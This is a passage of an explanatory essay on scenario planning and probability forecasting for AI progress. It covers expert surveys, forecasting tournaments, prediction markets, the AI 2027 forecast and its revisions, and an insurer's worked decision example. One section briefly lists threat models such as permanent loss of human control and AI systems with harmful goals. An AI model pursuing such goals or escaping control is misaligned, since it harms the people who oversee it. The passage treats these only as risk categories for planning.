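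They also criticise the "one percent doctrine", which treats a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty, and connect it with the American response to Iraq's supposed weapons programmes. The doctrine would justify the insurer spending up to $1 billion to prevent an expected loss of $10 million, while a plausibility filter would justify spending nothing. Multiplying the loss by its probability avoids both errors if the probability is roughly right.

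People may dismiss a small risk even when they are given its probability. Montgomery and Nelson also fault planners who round small chances down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies had warnings about aircraft being used as weapons but did not act on them because they considered such a plot highly unlikely.

To keep scenarios useful, Montgomery and Nelson recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future" that avoids heroic assumptions about technology. In 2020, one assumption they warned against was that humanity would soon reach the "singularity". Five years later, O'Reilly made an "economic singularity" one of its two main futures. A rule against far-fetched assumptions can exclude possibilities that planners soon need to consider, especially when a technology changes as fast as AI.

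### Searching millions of combinations

A planner could instead start with a catastrophe and work back to its causes. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk from AI, uses scenario planning partly for this purpose. *AI Clarity*, its 2024 research agenda, argues that the approach can uncover possibilities that narrower safety research overlooks.

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (Katzke, 2024) sets out the group's case in more detail. Because experts and forecasters have struggled to predict AI, Katzke wants strategists to compare policies across several futures. They would test each policy against "threat models", or routes to extinction, permanent loss of human control or dystopia. These routes include deliberate misuse, competitive pressure, accidents and AI systems with harmful goals. Strategists would also describe "theories of victory", or routes to avoiding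 catastrophe.

The number of possible futures quickly becomes unmanageable. A planner might vary the arrival date of transformative AI, the number of developers, the difficulty of making AI safe and so on. Course notes on Katzke's article by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, give the example of ten parameters with five possible values each. They produce

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations.

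Ten parameters with five possible values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, and examining each combination for one minute would take more than 18 years without a break. One corner of a two-axis scenario grid fixes two of the parameters, which still leaves 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations of the other eight. A catastrophe that needs several unusual conditions at once could be among them without appearing in the scenario written for that corner.

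According to Katzke, Kilian and colleagues handled an even larger set of 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts on each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters of the answers. Katzke points out that these scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. Clustering also favours futures that many experts expect, so it may discard rare, extreme ones.

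Katzke sees scenario planning as a complement to forecasting and expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others. Strategists would then have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely, so they would still need probabilities.

### Checking a 1% forecast

Those probabilities are especially hard to check for rare events. Goodwin and Wright reviewed eight methods, including statistical forecasting, expert judgement, prediction markets and scenario planning, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. Past data may contain no extreme events, and experts get too little feedback to learn from. Prediction markets can only cover events that somebody has thought of.

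Suppose a forecaster considers 100 independent events, each with a true chance of 1%. The probability that none of them happens is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each event had a true chance of 0.1%, the probability of a clean record, with none of 100 events happening, would be 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. That is only about two and a half times the probability at 1%, so a clean record is weak evidence for choosing between the two. Even after 300 events, a forecaster would still have a clean record about 5% of the time if the true chances were 1%.

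When an event doesn't happen, the Brier score barely distinguishes a 1% forecast, which scores 0.0001, from a 0.1% forecast, which scores 0.000001. Yet for an insurer covering a $1 billion loss, the first forecast implies an expected loss of $10 million and the second $1 million. Forecasts of AI risks are even harder to assess because one unexpected advance could cause several disasters at once, so the events are not independent. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

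The complaint that nobody can calibrate scenarios is weaker for extreme outcomes, because calibration is hard to establish there for any method. But a stated probability lets people compare the expected loss with the cost of a precaution.

Goodwin and Wright describe how to make such an estimate less arbitrary by breaking a rare event into more common steps. The insurer might estimate a 10% chance that intruders reach its AI supplier, a 20% chance that they then go undetected, and a 50% chance that the backups also fail. Multiplying the three gives 1%. The insurer may have data on some of these steps but, as with Race, other routes could lead to the same result.

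To find more routes to disaster, Goodwin and Wright suggest starting from the worst possible result for each of an organisation's objectives and asking what could cause it. The insurer's directors could assume that the firm is insolvent in 2030 and work backwards. The directors could also invite outsiders who disagree with them, though Goodwin and Wright don't know whether outsiders would have alerted the bank to the sub-prime crisis. Participants must still be able to explain how the disaster would come about, and this plausibility test would exclude an AI failure that nobody yet understands.

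Goodwin and Wright recommend protecting against such surprises in ways that don't depend on predicting the cause, such as flexible investments, diversification and insurance. The insurer could use two unrelated AI suppliers, keep enough trained staff to settle urgent claims by hand and hold extra cash.

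## Have probability forecasts, markets and expert surveys done better on AI?

People who made numerical forecasts about AI have mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. Anyone can see their errors because the forecasts gave probabilities or dates. Forecasts made a year ahead have been more accurate than those made several years ahead, but some one-year forecasts were also badly wrong.

### Surveys of AI researchers

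The best-known expert surveys, led by Katja Grace, ask researchers when machines will outperform people at every task. The median date for a 50% chance of this was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report this shift in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the team checked it and corrected errors, including invented citations.

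A shift of 13 years in one year suggests that respondents to the earlier survey had not allowed for much progress, although ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and gave forecasters good reason to change their minds. Asking about the same milestone in a different way also moves the date by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the change between surveys.

The 2023 survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is 69 years after its median for machines that outperform people at every task. This is odd, because such machines could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time the economy needs to put AI to use. The researchers surveyed may also have answered inconsistently, as people did when Tversky and Kahneman asked them about heart attacks.

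Nobody can score the 2047 date yet, but one survey question has had an early answer. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who publishes his own AI forecasts, had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

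A newer panel answers questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers an April and May 2026 survey that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the desk tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

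The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The panel also forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI had already made most of the progress the forecasters expected by the end of the year.

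Readers can misinterpret a survey even when the answers are sensible. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described three speeds of AI progress and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each as the closest match to the world of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid one. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability, and *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute changed the wording after criticism. An expected share differs from a probability because an expert who was sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress would also be sure that most would not.

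### Tournament forecasts against results

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results for the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. The table shows the probabilities the forecasters gave to four AI results that later happened.

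| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% earns a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% earns 0.84, against 0.25 for answering 50%.

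The four results were not independent, since one burst of progress in language models could raise every score in the table. The superforecasters may have made one large mistake, about the general speed of AI, that affected all four forecasts. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So their errors on AI don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

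Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat that rule either. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events, which suit simple rules.

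Accuracy on these questions was also not clearly related to people's views on long-term risk. Knowing who forecast AI benchmarks well is therefore little help in deciding whose estimate of the risk of human extinction to trust.

One-year forecasts have a better record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
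|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

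The forecasters did well on two of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they were unusually bullish about AI. Most of them had heard about the survey through a newsletter or social media account on AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to show much.

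### Prediction markets

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, pools people's predictions without requiring them to bet money. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They credit Metaculus with strong calibration on the questions it has resolved, but those questions cover many subjects other than AGI, so that record is not evidence of how accurate its AGI date is.

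Real-money markets have another difficulty over long periods, because traders discount distant payouts. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI exists in 2045, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A trader in 2026 who felt certain of winning would pay only about 47 cents, because $1 in 19 years is worth $1 ÷ 1.04¹⁹ ≈ $0.47 today. Someone who read that price as a probability would wrongly conclude that the trader saw a 47% chance of AGI.

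Sarma and colleagues add that long-range markets often have few traders, so a rich participant with a stake in AI could move the price. Platforms also need a precise test for AGI, and AI can pass a narrow test more easily than it can meet the broad idea of AGI. This may be one reason the platforms' AGI dates are earlier than those in expert surveys.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also has a record that people can check, because its story is full of dates and numbers. It describes AI becoming superhuman during 2027, with one ending in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", which makes it a scenario forecast and not scenario planning of Schwartz's kind.

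The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. These views are compatible because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 65% chance the event will happen later.

One of the models behind the dates estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder. It started from AI that could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success. In one version, the length of task that AI could handle first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. An endless series of doublings would then finish after

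4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

This version therefore predicts that AI will handle tasks of unlimited length within four years, whatever the starting length. A computational physicist who went through the code made this a main point of a long critique. When a Reddit user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The physicist also objected that the model treated the 10% figure as certain, even though the results depended heavily on it.

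Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for factual errors and accepted some of its points. He removed a weak argument and released an updated model that allowed for uncertainty about the 10%, but he still disagreed about method. The physicist accepted that the formula was defensible as an approximation over a short period. The dispute shows an advantage of publishing a model, since outsiders could find the assumption that produced the early dates.

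Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. At that pace, progress the AI 2027 scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

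The authors graded their own work, and the result depends on how they combined the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. In July 2026, a preliminary look at newer data also raised their main estimate to about 75%.

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

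A much larger change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they put five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

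Everyone who wrote the update now expects that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The revision relies heavily on one report about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Later that month, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

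### How far this record bears on Schwartz's method

None of these results tests scenario planning. A planner in 2022 could have included the Olympiad gold medal in a scenario of fast AI progress and left it out of a slow one, so one of the two would have been right whatever happened. A fair test would give scenarios to some managers and probabilities to others, then compare the quality of their decisions.

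The forecasters' mistakes still give planners a reason to keep scenarios that experts consider unlikely. If the insurer's directors had dropped every AI development that superforecasters gave less than a 10% chance, they would have dropped three of the four results in the tournament table. Those errors were all about AI's capabilities, whereas Schwartz thinks most of the uncertainty is about its adoption.

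The record on adoption is more mixed. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, an outcome that so far also fits Schwartz's view of jobs. But they underestimated revenue, and they expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%.

### Putting probabilities on signposts

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed combining scenario planning with probability forecasts. Planners first write several scenarios and choose signposts for each. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each signpost, and the planners update their view of the scenarios as results come in.

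The insurer could do this with the regulator's decision on automated refusals. Suppose the directors start with a 30% chance of Race and split the rest evenly among the other three futures. They think the regulator would approve automated refusals by the end of 2028 with a probability of 80% in Race, 60% in Overreach, 15% in Long plateau and 5% in Locked gate. Overall, approval then has a probability of

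0.30 × 0.80 + 0.233 × (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05) ≈ 0.43.

The insurer can score this forecast. If the regulator approves, the chance of Race rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.43, or about 56%. The full rebuild would then earn $8.4 million on average and the staged plan $7.4 million, so the directors should switch. If the regulator doesn't approve, the chance of Race falls to about 10% and the staged plan remains better.

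The calculation works only if the four futures don't overlap and the indicator is more likely in some of them than in others. If the directors thought approval equally likely in all four, they would learn nothing from the regulator's decision about which future was coming.

RAND and Metaculus have developed a similar procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. Planners agree on the decision and write scenarios, then break each one down into driving forces and observable signals. They turn the signals into precise questions for forecasters and feed the answers back into the scenarios. If a result contradicts an important assumption, the planners revisit the scenarios.

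Any scenario could produce hundreds of questions, so RAND and Metaculus choose among them by the value of information, meaning how much knowing the answer would improve a decision. For the insurer, knowing the regulator's decision before choosing a plan would raise the average profit from $5.3 million to about $5.8 million, so the answer is worth up to roughly $400,000. A question whose answer could not change the plan would be worth nothing. Schwartz's ranking of forces by importance and uncertainty is a rougher way of making the same choice.

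In one example, Metaculus's software used AI to break down the question of how the AI landscape will change now that companies sell agents as desktop products. It produced a map of smaller questions that forecasters could answer. The example shows how to divide a broad question, but it isn't evidence that people who use the map make better decisions.

Such questions are probably more useful as indicators when their deadlines are near, because the one-year benchmark forecasts were often close, while those from 2022 were far too low. But AI can nearly reach a year-end forecast within three weeks, so planners also need to update more than once a year.

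Sarma and colleagues reach a similar position after examining forecasts. They found too few resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated anyone is on AGI. They consider specific dates weak evidence, and the general shift towards earlier dates stronger evidence because it appears in surveys, markets and models. They advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one date, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

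They also want forecasts that depend on what decision-makers do. A government given a 20% chance of a serious AI accident still wouldn't know whether a new testing rule would help. Forecasters could estimate the chance with the rule and without it. Only one of those forecasts could be scored, since the government will either adopt the rule or not.

They suggest watching for two signposts, AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to reconsider plans that assume slow progress. But some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and if they are right, a government that begins preparing only when the signposts appear may not have time to finish.
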